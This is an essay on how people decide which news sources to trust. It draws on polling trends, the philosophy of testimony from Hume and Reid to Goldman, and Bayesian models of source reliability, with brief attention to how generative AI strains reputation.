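# How people decide which news sources to trust, and whether reputation still works after generative AI

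## What trust in news means and how much of it there is

Trust in news is an audience's readiness to believe, without checking, what news organisations report. Pollsters have measured it since 1972, and it matters because readers can rarely check. A woman in Ohio might read that a chemical plant upstream has leaked solvent into the river for two years. The reporter cites internal company documents and three former employees, but she has never seen the documents, the employees are anonymous, and she cannot test the water herself. If she believes the report, it is because somebody published it. Philosophers call anything that people believe on that basis testimony.

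A reader who looks a story up still has to rely on other people. For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked Americans how they would verify information about that year's congressional elections. Radcliffe and Burton (2026), in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks*, report that 37 per cent named an internet search and that no other method drew more than 8 per cent. A search leads to more articles by strangers, and the reader has to decide again whom to believe.

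Her trust is her attitude toward the outlet, while trustworthiness is how accurate and honest the outlet actually is. If she dismisses a careful outlet's story, she keeps drinking the water. If she believes a careless outlet's false story, she buys bottled water needlessly and blames a company that did nothing wrong. A campaign to raise trust in all outlets would make the first mistake rarer but the second more common, so more trust is not always better. A better goal is to raise discernment, the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Discernment is zero for a reader who believes everything and for one who rejects everything.

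A reader cannot observe whether an outlet is trustworthy, so she relies on its reputation, which is what others believe about its past conduct. She uses it to predict whether the outlet's next report will be accurate. She also needs something that links the article on her screen to that reputation. Researchers use the term "source cue" for any sign of where a report comes from, such as a logo, a byline, a web address or an outside rating.

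The renaming of the American cable channel MSNBC suggests that an outlet's reputation may depend partly on its name. The channel became MS NOW in late 2025, but its programming remained largely the same, according to NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands’ trust levels* (2026). YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) found that 34 per cent of Americans did not know how trustworthy the channel's news was, double the 17 per cent of a year before. Its net trust, the share who call an outlet's news trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy, fell by 12 points. YouGov suggests that the unfamiliar name may account for part of the fall, but how much is unclear, because CBS kept its name and its net trust fell just as much.

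Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, strains this arrangement. A stranger can now easily imitate the look of a careful newspaper or make a deepfake, a generated or altered recording that shows something that did not happen. Newsrooms use the same systems to produce genuine reports. A reader who knows all this may begin to doubt honest outlets too.

### General trust, trust in an outlet, and use

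Opinion polls are the main evidence on how much people trust the news. People who quote them often treat trust in "the news", trust in a particular outlet, and regular use of that outlet as the same thing. The three measures produce such different numbers that the conclusion can depend on which one they quote.

The best-known measure of general trust comes from the polling firm Gallup. It asks Americans how much trust they have in newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly", and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount" (Gallup, *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*, 2025). In September 2026, a third of Americans gave one of those answers (Saad, *U.S. Media Trust*, 2026). The widest international measure is the Digital News Report, an annual online survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, which in 2026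 reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Across those markets, 37 per cent trusted the news (University of Oxford, *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*). The American figure was 25 per cent.

Trust was higher when the same survey asked about specific outlets. For Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026), respondents rated popular brands from 0 to 10, and the institute counted any score of 6 or more as trust. According to figures published by NewscastStudio, 56 per cent trusted local television news and 53 per cent trusted local newspapers. The BBC stood at 47 per cent, the New York Times at 43, CNN at 40 and Fox News at 33. Yahoo News came last of the 15 at 31 per cent, still above the 25 per cent for news overall.

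Part of the difference comes from the method, since each brand's score leaves out people who have never heard of it. But a question about "the news" can also make people think of outlets they dislike and never open, while a question about the local station is about something they may have watched for years. Jim Egan, the report's lead author, said in the University of Oxford's announcement that people still largely trust the news providers they know best. People can therefore have little trust in news generally but a good deal in particular sources, and the woman in Ohio has to judge a particular source.

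These scores add up personal opinions and are not an objective assessment of an outlet's trustworthiness, as the Reuters Institute states. The institute stopped showing them as a bar chart because readers took the chart for a league table.

Opinions also divide sharply by party. YouGov, which asked 2,102 American citizens about 48 outlets in May 2026, found net trust in CNN 85 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and net trust in Fox News 85 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Only 10 of the 48 outlets had positive net trust in both parties, including the Weather Channel and several business titles. Many respondents are probably reporting whose side they think a channel is on as well as how accurate they think it is. If both parties were rating accuracy alone, at least one of them would have to be badly wrong about each channel. Either way, an outlet has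 at least two reputations, and which one a reader hears depends on the people around her.

Some widely used news sources have low net trust. More Americans had got news from Fox News in the previous month than from any other news outlet (36 per cent), yet its net trust, at minus 10, was among the lowest on the list. This is partly because 58 per cent of Republicans had used Fox News, while the net score combines the ratings of its regular viewers with those of people who would never watch it. The gap is harder to explain for social media. Some 40 per cent of Americans had got news from Facebook, more than from any single news outlet, although its net trust was minus 24. TikTok's net trust was minus 32, but 17 per cent had got news from it.

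Some of what people read on Facebook comes from news outlets they do trust, which weakens the contrast a little. YouGov also found that outlets with more users generally have higher net trust, but the relation is loose, and audience size is a misleading guide to trust in some of the largest sources in the country. People use a source because it is free, amusing or already open on their phone. The Reuters Institute's audience figures also depend on which brands respondents remember using in the past week, and the institute warns that these answers are no substitute for web analytics or television ratings.

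Even for a single kind of trust, the same survey answers can support the claim that few Americans trust the media or that most do, depending on how much trust is counted. In the AP-NORC survey, 27 per cent of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust in public broadcasters, and no other source of information scored higher. But Radcliffe and Burton point out that majorities had at least a moderate amount of trust in public broadcasting, local news and national news.

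### The trends

In the 1970s between 68 and 72 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they trusted the mass media. When Gallup next asked, in 1997, 53 per cent did. The figure fell to 44 per cent in 2004 and has not returned to a majority since. After a low of 32 per cent in the election year of 2016, it rose to 45 per cent in 2018. Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* recorded 31 per cent in 2024, and in 2025 the figure fell to 28 per cent, the first reading below 30.

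Trust rose to 33 per cent in 2026, ending the decline. Republicans accounted for the rise. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that their trust rose from 8 to 22 per cent in a year, while Democrats' fell from 51 to 50 per cent. Fischer also notes that the interviews ended before the White House barred several outlets that month, so the bans cannot have affected the answers.

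In 2026, general trust in news fell in 29 of the 48 markets in the Digital News Report, most steeply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. The average was 37 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 2015. Trust in the United States fell five points, from 30 per cent to 25.

Two respected surveys of the same country in the same year found trust moving in opposite directions, and a third adds to the confusion. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) found that 62 per cent of 5,193 adults had "a lot of" or "some" trust in information from national news organisations, up from 56 per cent in September 2025. The share was 75 per cent for local news organisations.

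The levels differ because the surveys ask different questions, and "some trust" is an easy standard to meet. The directions may differ because of timing. Pew Research Center recorded 67 per cent in March 2025 and 56 per cent that September. A survey that compares one spring with the next could catch that drop, while one that compares two Septembers would catch the partial recovery. The dates fit this explanation reasonably well. YouGov polled in May and found average net trust slightly down, and the Reuters Institute published its results in June, while the two surveys that found a rise both took place in September. Swings of this size within months are also a reason not to rely much on any single year's figures.

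### What the trends can reveal about AI

In September 2022, 34 per cent of Americans trusted the media, according to Gallup's *Americans' Trust In Media Remains Near Record Low*. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to a mass public. Trust had therefore fallen by roughly half since the 1970s before most people had seen a generated news photograph or article. Four years after the 2022 survey, the figure was one point lower.

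| Percentage who trust | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass media, all adults (Gallup) | 34 | 28 | 33 |
| Mass media, Republicans (Gallup) | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Mass media, Democrats (Gallup) | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Mass media, independents (Gallup) | 27 | 27 | 31 |
| National news organisations, all adults (Pew Research Center) | 61 | 56 | 62 |
| Social media sites, all adults (Pew Research Center) | 33 | 37 | 38 |
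| News overall, US respondents (Reuters Institute) | 26 | 30 | 25 |

Trust barely changed in the top row, but among Democrats it fell 20 points in four years, with almost all of the fall coming by 2025, and among Republicans it rose eight points. AI does not easily explain these opposite changes, because generated images and articles circulate among supporters of both parties. Politics is a more natural explanation, given that control of the White House changed hands in 2025 and several large news companies changed owners or editors. At CBS News, for example, the new owners installed an editor-in-chief known for attacking the left after a merger, and Democrats' net trust in CBS fell by 32 points within a year, the largest fall that YouGov reported for any outlet.

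Partisanship also has limits as an explanation for trust in news. Pew Research Center found that trust rose between 2025 and 2026 by six points among Republicans and four among Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party. Something else may have raised trust slightly that year, while AI-generated material was spreading.

The flat totals also don't show that AI has had no effect, because trust might have recovered further without it. The correlation between AI exposure and trust depends on which polls are used. The share of Americans who say they see AI-generated information online every day rose from 36 to 46 per cent in the year to May 2026, and in the same YouGov survey average net trust in outlets fell from plus 9 to plus 6. But trust rose in the September polls, so comparing the growth in exposure with those polls gives the opposite correlation. The international decline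 is also hard to attribute to AI. AI reached all 48 markets, but trust fell in only 29 of them, and over the same period social media and video networks overtook both television and news organisations' own websites and apps as the most widely used route to news. Isolating the effect of AI requires comparing people who have encountered AI fakes with similar people who have not, which is why researchers turned to experiments.

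These polls all track the level of trust, which can hold steady while people shift their trust from careful outlets to careless ones. Better polling of the same kind would not solve this problem. In the American polls, the closest measure of how far people discriminate between sources is the gap between trust in news organisations and trust in social media sites. In the Pew Research Center series, 76 per cent of Americans trusted national news organisations in 2016 and 34 per cent trusted social media, a gap of 42 points. The gap had fallen to 28 points by August 2022 and 24 by September 2026. It is now only eight points among adults under 30, against 45 among those aged 65 and over. The comparison is rough, because the question wording has changed over the years and social media carry good reporters' work as well as bad. Still, it suggests that Americans distinguish less between kinds of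 source than they did a decade ago, and that most of the change came before generative AI.

The national average is of little use to the woman in Ohio. She has one article in front of her, and she needs the name at the top to help her judge whether the river is safe. Generative AI raises the question of whether reputation still helps readers tell good sources from bad ones.

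## Why it can be rational to believe a report one cannot check

The woman in Ohio has only other people's word that the plant is leaking solvent. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when it is reasonable to believe something on that basis. Most agree that it can be, but they disagree about whether she first needs evidence that the source is reliable or only needs to have no reason to think it unreliable.

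### Hume and Reid

David Hume argues in *Of Miracles* (1748) that only experience can teach us that reports usually match the facts, because he sees no necessary link between what people say and what is true. Experience also teaches us that reports match the facts because people remember fairly well, tend towards the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Our confidence in a report should therefore depend on how often similar reports have proved true. Hume lists reasons to lower it, such as when witnesses contradict each other, have a stake in what they say or insist too violently. He also requires better witnesses for more unusual events.

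Thomas Reid held that people trust what others tell them before experience gives them a reason to. In a chapter of 1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two natural tendencies: speakers tend to tell the truth, and listeners tend to believe them. Even the greatest liars, he writes, tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because only lying needs a motive. He argues that trust is strongest in small children, who believe whatever they hear, and that experience later limits it. If trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children and grow with age.

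Trust may begin that way, but a natural habit can still be a bad one. Reid makes a better, practical argument that if people believed only what they had first examined, most could not find grounds for even a thousandth of what they hear, and children could learn nothing. It is hard to defend a standard as reasonable if it would leave nearly everyone ignorant.

The dispute hardly matters for a newspaper the woman has read for twenty years, because Hume and Reid would both tell her to use what she knows about the paper. Reid accepted that the character, number and disinterestedness of witnesses can strengthen testimony so much that the natural authority of testimony is "very inconsiderable" by comparison. They would disagree about a local news site she has never seen. Hume would have her ask how reports from such sites have usually turned out, and would say she has no grounds for belief if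 she doesn't know. Reid would let her believe the site until something counts against it.

Hume's position is now called reductionism, because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. Reid's is called non-reductionism. Each position faces a serious objection.

Reductionism requires checks that nobody has made. To establish that people generally tell the truth, a reader would have to compare many reports with the facts, and she has seen few of the facts herself. She did not watch the battles in her history book or run the trials behind her medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the problem with checking reports against other people's reports, an objection associated with the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. If she confirms Alice's word by asking Bill, she needs Carly to vouch for Bill,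 and then she must either go back to Alice or keep finding new people indefinitely. Even a finding that people generally tell the truth would be of limited use, since a friend who is reliable about music may be unreliable about politics.

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) offers some support for Hume's view. The first statements a child hears are mostly about things that both speaker and child can see, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. A child could therefore learn quite early, and first-hand, that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not press the point, and it would not help the woman in Ohio much, because people's reliability about cats and toys is weak evidence for what anonymous employees say about solvent.

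Non-reductionism seems to license gullibility. If a reader needs no positive reason to believe a report, she may accept an anonymous blogger's word as long as nothing tells against it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a case in which an alien drops what looks like a diary in English and the finder believes every entry. The finder has no evidence against the diary, but also no reason to think that aliens use these words as we do or that the diary is sincere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* replies that somebody who woke up in an unknown place and saw a landscape through a window would believe the landscape was real without first ruling out that the window was a screen. If default belief is acceptable in that case, it may be acceptable for the diary too.

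The reply has some force against anyone who wants evidence for everything. It is weaker for news, because adult readers have relevant experience, including of unfamiliar websites that sometimes deceive. Reid's reasoning also supports a narrower rule than the one his critics attack. He thought that people tell the truth unless something tempts them to lie, which is a reason to believe a neighbour who mentions a smell from the river. It gives much less reason to believe an article that a program generated, since there may be nobody who believed a given sentence in it.

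### Monitoring the speaker

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, keeps Hume's demand for evidence but requires much less of it. A listener needs evidence only that this speaker is trustworthy about this claim, not that testimony in general is reliable. This position is known as local reductionism. Fricker counts a speaker as trustworthy if the statement is sincere and the speaker is competent on the subject, meaning that the claim would be true if she sincerely asserted it.

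According to Fricker, a listener has to monitor a speaker to judge whether he is sincere and competent. This mostly happens without conscious thought and does not require an investigation, but the listener must be alert enough to notice and respond to any signs of dishonesty or incompetence. While she stays alert, she may assume that the speaker is sincere. She may also assume that he is competent on everyday matters, such as his name, workplace or breakfast. On subjects that people often get wrong, she needs specific knowledge of his abilities and circumstances to judge him competent.

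A chemical leak is a subject of the second kind. A former employee is competent by default about where he worked and what he saw there, but not about how much solvent reached the river. So by Fricker's standard, the woman needs to know something specific about whoever vouches for the story. She has never met the reporter, so she has to rely on the outlet's reputation.

*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) uses research on lie detection to argue that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) describes a typical experiment, in which people watch short clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge whether each is telling the truth. A review of 384 research samples found accuracy within a few percentage points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even for professionals and for people who had known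 the speaker a long time.

Herbert adds an argument that would hold even if people were good at spotting lies. Somebody who wants mostly red marbles can pick blindfolded from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Likewise, if most speakers are honest, believing everything will produce mostly true beliefs. Herbert concludes that if monitoring is necessary for knowledge, the reason cannot be that belief would be unreliable without it.

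These arguments are weaker against the careful newspaper reader than against the careful listener. The experiments test whether people can detect lies from fidgeting, eye movements or tone of voice, none of which a newspaper reader ever had. She can check whether a report fits what she already knows and how accurate the source has been, and Herbert grants that the experiments do not obviously test this kind of check. The marble argument also sets a low standard. A reader who believes everything where 90 per cent of reports are true will be right 90 per cent of the time, but her discernment is zero because she accepts every false report too. The 90 per cent figure is also only an illustration. Herbert expects honesty to be common because liars risk resentment, lost standing and exclusion from the group, but the anonymous owner of a website risks very little of this.

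In *It takes two to tango*, Lackey (2006) rejects both traditional positions in favor of a hybrid view that places requirements on both speaker and listener. The speaker must in fact be reliable, and the listener must have enough reasons of her own that relying on the speaker is not irrational. Because the speaker's reliability also helps justify the belief, the listener's reasons can be weaker than reductionists require. She still needs some, which rules out believing the alien diary.

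Suppose two equally careful readers see the same story, one in a reputable newspaper and the other on a convincing imitation of it whose owner prints whatever attracts clicks. On Lackey's view, only the first reader's belief is justified, although the second did nothing wrong. That seems right as a description of who has learned something from the story. But it gives neither reader any advice, because they cannot see what makes the two cases different and can only improve their own reasons for believing what they read.

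### From one witness to a newsroom

The examples in this debate mostly involve one person telling another something, but a news report passes through several people, none of whom holds all the evidence. John Hardwig's account in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) suits such cases. He argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to think that *other people* have good reasons to believe it. Hardwig does not count her reasons, which are about the people, as evidence for the claim itself. The woman in Ohio may know quite a lot about who tends to check a story before printing it, even if she knows nothing about solvents.

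Hardwig goes further and argues that deferring to others is sometimes the rational course, because an expert is better placed to judge than a layperson. If the woman tried to settle the question of the leak by reading a few company documents herself, she would probably do worse than by relying on somebody competent.

Suppose one of the former employees saw a supervisor open a drain valve at night. When his account reaches the woman, she relies on his eyesight, memory and honesty, and on his ability to tell solvent from dirty water. She relies on the reporter to have confirmed that he really worked there, asked whether he left with a grudge, compared his account with the documents and quoted him fairly. She also relies on the editor, who has probably never met him, to have asked the reporter for names and notes, sought the company's answer and been willing to drop the story if it was weak.

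A news agency, which supplies reports to other outlets, then sends out a shorter version. The woman relies on the agency to keep the qualifications, so that "documents suggest" does not become "documents prove", and to say whether its own staff confirmed anything. Finally, she reads the story on her local paper's website, relying on the page really being the paper's and on her understanding it correctly. A photograph of the open valve would let her skip some of these steps, if photographs are hard to fake.

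The reliability of a news report depends less on how many people it passes through than on whether they test it or merely relay it. If the witness, reporter, editor and agency each had a 95 per cent chance of passing the truth on intact, and none of them corrected anyone else's mistakes, the story would arrive intact only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). But a good editor does correct mistakes, and a report that has survived an editor's questions is more reliable than the reporter's first draft. Readers often cannot tell from the finished article whether anyone tested the story.

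### Choosing between two outlets

Hardwig calls a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind". Goldman thinks this is too strong. A layperson usually cannot share an expert's reasons, but she can have her own grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He discusses five sources of such grounds: the arguments the experts present, agreement from other experts, assessments by third parties, evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

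Goldman had disagreements between scientists or expert witnesses in mind, but news outlets contradict each other too. Suppose a regional newspaper reports the leak, but a business news site reports that no solvent escaped and that the documents describe harmless cooling water. The woman has to decide which report to believe, if either.

She can start with the arguments. Goldman separates statements that only an expert can assess from those that a layperson can also assess. She cannot tell whether the chemical codes in the documents refer to solvent, but she may know whether the plant was running on the night in question if she lives nearby and remembers the strike that closed it. Even where she cannot follow the chemistry, she can see whether each side answers the other. If the newspaper responds to the cooling-water explanation and the business site never mentions the three employees, that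 is some evidence that the newspaper has the better case. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching instead of knowledge. Outlets also seldom argue with each other directly, so she will often have only two separate articles to compare, and a fluent article is easy to produce.

Next she might count how many other outlets support each side. This is tempting, but Goldman shows that numbers alone can be worthless. He measures the weight of a report by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that the newspaper would publish the story with a probability of 0.8 if there were a leak and 0.2 if there were none. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. When a second outlet carries the story as well, the ratio for the two reports together is the first ratio multiplied by this fraction:

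P(second publishes | first has published, leak) ÷ P(second publishes | first has published, no leak)

If the second outlet reprints 90 per cent of the newspaper's stories without checking them, both probabilities are 0.9, so the fraction is 1 and the combined ratio is still 4. If the second outlet sends its own reporter, and would publish with a probability of 0.8 if there was a leak and 0.2 if there was not, the fraction is 4 and the combined ratio rises to 16. An outlet that reprints only 40 per cent of the newspaper's stories without checking them also adds no evidence, as long as its choice of stories does not depend on whether they are true.

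Forty local papers that carry one agency's text therefore amount to one report. The woman gets more evidence only from an outlet that could have caught the error. Goldman describes two ways an outlet might do this. It may reach the story by its own route, for example through a different employee, or it may start from the newspaper's story, look for reasons why it might be wrong and find that those reasons fail. A few such outlets can outweigh many more that repeat one another. But while she can easily count the outlets, she may have no way to see how each one got the story.

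Third-party assessments include prizes, professional credentials and published ratings of outlets. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because whoever awards a credential is vouching for the holder's methods and knowledge. Like other forms of agreement, they add little evidence when they aren't independent, so ten awards from judges who follow one another's choices are about as much evidence as one. The woman also needs some reason to trust the judges. An award for past reporting is also weak evidence about a particular story unless the same people used the same methods to report it.

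A source's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies could be choosing to fund studies of their most promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap, but a reader who knew the sponsor would still have good reason for caution. If the business site depends on advertising from chemical companies, the woman should give its denial less weight. She should also consider what the newspaper gains, since a story about a poisoned river attracts readers. Goldman notes that both sides often have compromising interests, and that a bias shared by a whole profession is much harder for an outsider to detect. Readers also disagree about who is biased, often along party lines, so many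 Americans would reach opposite answers using this test.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He argues that she can use them even if she cannot tell who is right about chemical leaks now, because she may later be able to check a claim that she cannot check when it is made. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a layperson may be unable to judge a mechanic's claim that a certain repair will fix a car, but she can see whether the car works afterward. When someone is repeatedly right about such things before others can know, and there were too many possible answers for a lucky guess to be likely, a layperson can infer that this person has some special way of knowing.

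News outlets often make claims like this. They report that a factory will close in March, that prosecutors are about to charge the mayor, or that a candidate has won an election while officials are still counting votes. The woman could in principle note what the newspaper and the business site each said and later compare their claims with what happened.

### Checking sources by other sources

Hardly anyone keeps such notes. Most of what people think they know about an outlet's record comes from other sources, such as friends, rival outlets or the outlet's own corrections column. The woman may believe the newspaper was right about a bribery case five years ago because a television station later reported the conviction. That gives her a reason to trust the newspaper only if she can trust the station, and her opinion of the station rests on further reports. This is the same circularity as in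 the example of Alice, Bill and Carly.

Claims that later become checkable offer the most direct solution, but fewer of them can be checked first-hand than one might think. If an outlet names the winner on election night, the woman can later compare that with the official result, but she learns the official result from other people too. This later testimony is better because officials have to certify the count in public, supporters of the loser have every reason to look for mistakes, and within weeks somebody takes office and begins to sign laws. An outlet that named the wrong winner could not hide it for long. Local news gives her some claims she can check first-hand, such as a report that a bridge is closed, which she can confirm by driving there, or an account of a council meeting she attended.

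These checks can mislead her about the stories that matter most. An outlet may be excellent on bridges and election results but careless with anonymous documents. A careless outlet can also build a perfect record on checkable matters by copying a good one. An outlet shows that it can find things out for itself only when it reports them correctly before they are common knowledge. She should therefore give more weight to an earlier investigation that a court later confirmed than to a thousand correct football scores.

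Even a few direct checks can justify a good deal of further trust. Goldman points out that a layperson who has verified some experts can reasonably trust the people they train and others they vouch for. If a reader knows from experience that a local reporter is careful, the reporter's opinion of an editor is some evidence of whether the editor can be trusted, and so is the editor's decision to hire the reporter. Each further step justifies less trust, because a good reporter may be a poor judge of colleagues.

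Agreement between sources with opposed interests also helps to break the circle. Reid noticed that when witnesses could not have colluded, and it would be incredible for them to agree by chance, their agreement can be overwhelming evidence even if none of them is convincing alone. If the company's filing to a regulator mentions a loss of solvent in the month that the employees describe, the woman does not need a high opinion of either side, because the company had no wish to help the newspaper. Agreement between two outlets with the same owner or the same politics would be much weaker evidence.

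The woman must still trust that the regulator published the real filing and that the reporter she relies on is not an elaborate fraud. A non-reductionist would reply that it was a mistake to demand a starting point free of testimony, since nobody can meet a comparable demand for perception or memory. People check one memory against another without concluding that memory is worthless. On this view, the woman may begin with some trust she cannot justify and revise it as sources confirm or contradict one another. Fricker reaches a similar conclusion from the reductionist side. She concedes that no adult could justify all testimony from scratch, because children acquire language and a picture of the world through simple trust, but she argues that an adult can still use that picture to assess each new speaker.

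This seems the most defensible answer to the regress, though it has the drawback that the sources a person trusts at first affect which ones she ends up trusting. Someone raised among people who trusted only one channel will use that channel to check the others, and may find that they fail. Checkable claims and sources with opposed interests can correct her, but only if she comes across them and accepts them as evidence.

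Some philosophers think that laypeople should often give up trying to choose between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that assessing the experts is more promising than assessing the issue oneself, but denies that it will reliably lead from doubt to a better justified judgment. Goldman, whose own conclusion is modest, admits that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research two expert witnesses' records, and that a layperson will only occasionally know the records she needs.

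If the newspaper and the business site look equally credible to the woman in Ohio, it may be rational for her to believe neither yet. She can still buy bottled water, because it is cheap and the harm from solvent could be serious. If the state tests the river and publishes the results, she will have a reason to trust one outlet a little more the next time they disagree.

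## How a report and the reader's opinion of its source change each other

If the state's tests confirm the leak, the woman in Ohio should think better of the newspaper that reported it. Usually there are no such tests, so she has to judge the report and the newspaper together, using her opinion of each to revise her opinion of the other. Probability theory provides a way to calculate how much each opinion should change.

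The basic tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. In the rule below, H means that the claim is true, ¬H means that it is false, and E is the evidence, here that an outlet has published the claim. The vertical line means "given".

P(H | E) ÷ P(¬H | E) = [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | ¬H)] × [P(H) ÷ P(¬H)]

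The last bracket is the reader's prior odds, her odds before she sees the report. The middle bracket is the likelihood ratio, which Goldman used to weigh a report. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, her odds after she sees the report.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.1 probability that her mayor is about to resign, and an outlet then reports it. She believes the outlet would report this with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 90. Her odds rise from 1/9 to 10, a probability of about 0.91. The same report from an anonymous account with a likelihood ratio of 3 would have raised her odds only to 1/3, a probability of 0.25.

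Publishing false stories lowers an outlet's ratio more than missing true ones. If the first outlet missed half of the true stories it now catches, the ratio would fall to 45, and the reader would still give the story a 0.83 probability of being true. If the outlet instead published false stories of this kind with a probability of 0.1 rather than 0.01, she would give it 0.5.

The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) describes two ways to do it. The first is to compare past results with known outcomes, as the makers of a pregnancy test do when they check its results against whether the women who took it turned out to be pregnant. Goldman's track records work in the same way, but they require outcomes that the reader can observe, and many news stories concern single events whose truth she never learns for certain. The second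 is to judge the source by how plausible its claim seems. If a stranger tells her that the Earth is flat, she should think this slightly more likely than before, and the stranger much less reliable.

People's opinions of a report and of its source do seem to affect each other. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn, von Gerber and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which participants thought better of sources that told them what they expected to hear. Participants also moved towards the claims of reliable sources and away from those of unreliable ones.

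### Judging the report and the source together

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of this double judgement in 2003. It allows only two kinds of source, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain in *Formal models of source reliability*. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one asserts the claim with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not it is true. The reader does not know which kind of source she is reading, so she gives it a probability *r* of being reliable. No real newspaper works like either kind, but the model is meant only as a rough picture for a reader who knows little about how a source goes wrong.

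Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5. If the claim is true, the source will assert it either because it is reliable or because it is unreliable and happens to say so:

r + (1 − r)a = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

If the claim is false, only an unreliable source will assert it, so the probability that it is asserted is (1 − r)a = 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9.

Suppose two people read the newspaper's report of the solvent leak. One has smelled chemicals by the river for months and already puts the probability of a leak at 0.7. Her neighbour, who used to inspect the plant's pipes, puts it at 0.01. The report raises her odds from 7/3 to 21, a probability of about 0.95, and his from 1/99 to 9/99, a probability of about 0.08.

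The same rule gives their new opinions of the newspaper. A reliable newspaper would report the leak only if there was one, so each reader's probability that it would do so is their prior for the leak, *h*. An unreliable newspaper would report it with probability *a*. The likelihood ratio for the newspaper's reliability is therefore h ÷ a, and the prior odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The woman's odds become 4 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 5.6, a probability of about 0.85. The neighbour's become 4 × 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08, a probability of about 0.07.

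Both readers did the arithmetic correctly, but the same article moved their trust in the newspaper in opposite directions. A reader's trust rises if her prior is higher than *a* and falls if it is lower. If the leak is real, the neighbour now distrusts the newspaper because of an accurate report.

The disagreement then spreads. Suppose the newspaper next reports that the mayor is about to resign, which both readers had thought 10 per cent likely.

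| Probability, in each reader's opinion | Woman | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, before the first report | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Leak, after it | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Newspaper reliable, before the first report | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Newspaper reliable, after it | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Mayor to resign, before the second report | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mayor to resign, after it | 0.58 | 0.11 |

They agreed about the mayor until the newspaper wrote about him, and now they disagree, although his plans have nothing to do with solvent. Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which this kind of "source filtering" divides a whole population into two camps that disagree on almost everything, even when the issues have no logical connection. Fredrik Jansson, quoted in the Institute for Futures Studies' *How polarized groups form when we care more about who is speaking*, says it is enough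 that people mostly trust information from those who already think roughly as they do. Some of the large party gap in trust in CNN and Fox News could have arisen this way, though a model can show only that this is possible.

The order of the stories matters too, unless the reader has a very good memory. If the neighbour had read about the mayor first, while he still trusted the newspaper, he would have given the resignation a probability of 0.5. After reading the leak story, he should lower that to 0.11. Merdes and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational reader would have to remember every past report and recalculate everything whenever a new one came in, which nobody does.

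A good deal also depends on *a*. A careless source answering a yes-or-no question might as well toss a coin, but one that invents a detailed story is unlikely to hit on any particular one. Suppose the leak comes from one of 100 valves, all equally likely, and a former employee names valve 63. The reader gives him a 50% chance of being reliable. If he is unreliable, he has picked a valve at random, so *a* is only 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 101 and her belief that the leak comes from valve 63 rises from 0.01 to about 0.5. If a second employee of the same kind, who has never spoken to the first, also names valve 63, her belief reaches 0.99. With only two valves, the same testimony would raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. Her final belief is higher with 100 valves, even though each valve was less likely at the start, because two careless witnesses would hardly ever name the same one by accident. Bovens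 and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. A surprising report therefore need not damage an outlet's reputation, provided the report is specific and others confirm it independently.

### Whether judging sources by plausibility makes beliefs more accurate

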